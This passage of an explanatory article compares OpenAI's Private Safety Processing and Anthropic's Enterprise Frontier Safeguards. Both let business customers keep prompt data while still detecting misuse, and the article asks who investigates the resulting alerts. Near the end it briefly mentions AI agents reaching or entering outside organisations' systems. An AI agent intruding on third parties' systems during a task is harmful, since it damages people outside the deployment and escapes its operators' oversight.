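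The main argument for the rule was that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involved credentials stolen from the company's business customers. Someone using stolen credentials looks like a legitimate customer unless the developer has stored data on that customer's normal activity to compare with the new traffic.

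Customers disliked the rule, as Anthropic had expected. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Refusals like the foundation's also hurt safety, because they leave fewer outside tests that could find problems.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI offered a different answer on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. It works as follows:

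1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses go into storage that the customer controls. As an alternative, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated system examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and the severity of the activity, but none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it in its own systems.
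5. If OpenAI restricts the customer's access, the customer can appeal and may choose to share the relevant content.

One exception already applied to every arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them, because the law requires the company to report such material.

*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported that early customers were testing the system and that OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an available control and referred to the white paper. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

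The documentation also contains conditions that the August announcement did not mention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a specific model after written notice. It can then keep the content in encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Its promise that staff cannot see the content therefore depends on which arrangement applies.

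Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, and sends its flags to the customer. Anthropic planned to make the scheme broadly available later that autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until then. Snowflake was among the companies that helped design the scheme.

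| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI, private retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, safety retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI |
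| Anthropic, covered models from June | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer |

The two companies' schemes have become very similar. Both require the developer's software to read the text wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". When that article appeared, neither company had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit.

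Two technologies could make the promise easier to check, and Tetali discusses both in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation lets the customer verify which program is running there. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, but the talk covers the general approach and does not describe Private Safety Processing. It lists software updates among the unsolved problems, presumably because every update changes the program that the customer has verified. A safety monitor needs frequent updates because misuse keeps changing.

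### Who investigates the alert

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without reducing it. He considers Private Safety Processing a way to detect abuse, not a forensic record, and notes that OpenAI has not claimed otherwise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes a similar point about Anthropic's scheme, telling customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff."

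If a bank received 100 flags a day at Snowflake's precision and its staff spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 17 staff hours a day and confirm three or four cases. OpenAI and Anthropic may achieve better precision, but neither gave a figure when announcing its scheme.

The customer is still the right party to judge most alerts, because it knows who authorised what. OpenAI would see only a category and a severity, and many of Snowflake's 561 authorised sessions might look like attacks from those alone. If OpenAI suspended a customer on that basis, the customer would have to give up some of its privacy to prove the work was legitimate.

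An outside victim is in a weaker position. OpenAI could notify more than 100 organisations because it held the records of the agents that had reached them. If a bank's agent entered another company's system, the bank would hold the record of what the agent did, and OpenAI would have at most a label. For the victim to be warned, the bank would have to recognise the intrusion and decide to report its own agent. When they announced their schemes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked customers to warn outsiders affected by the customers' agents.
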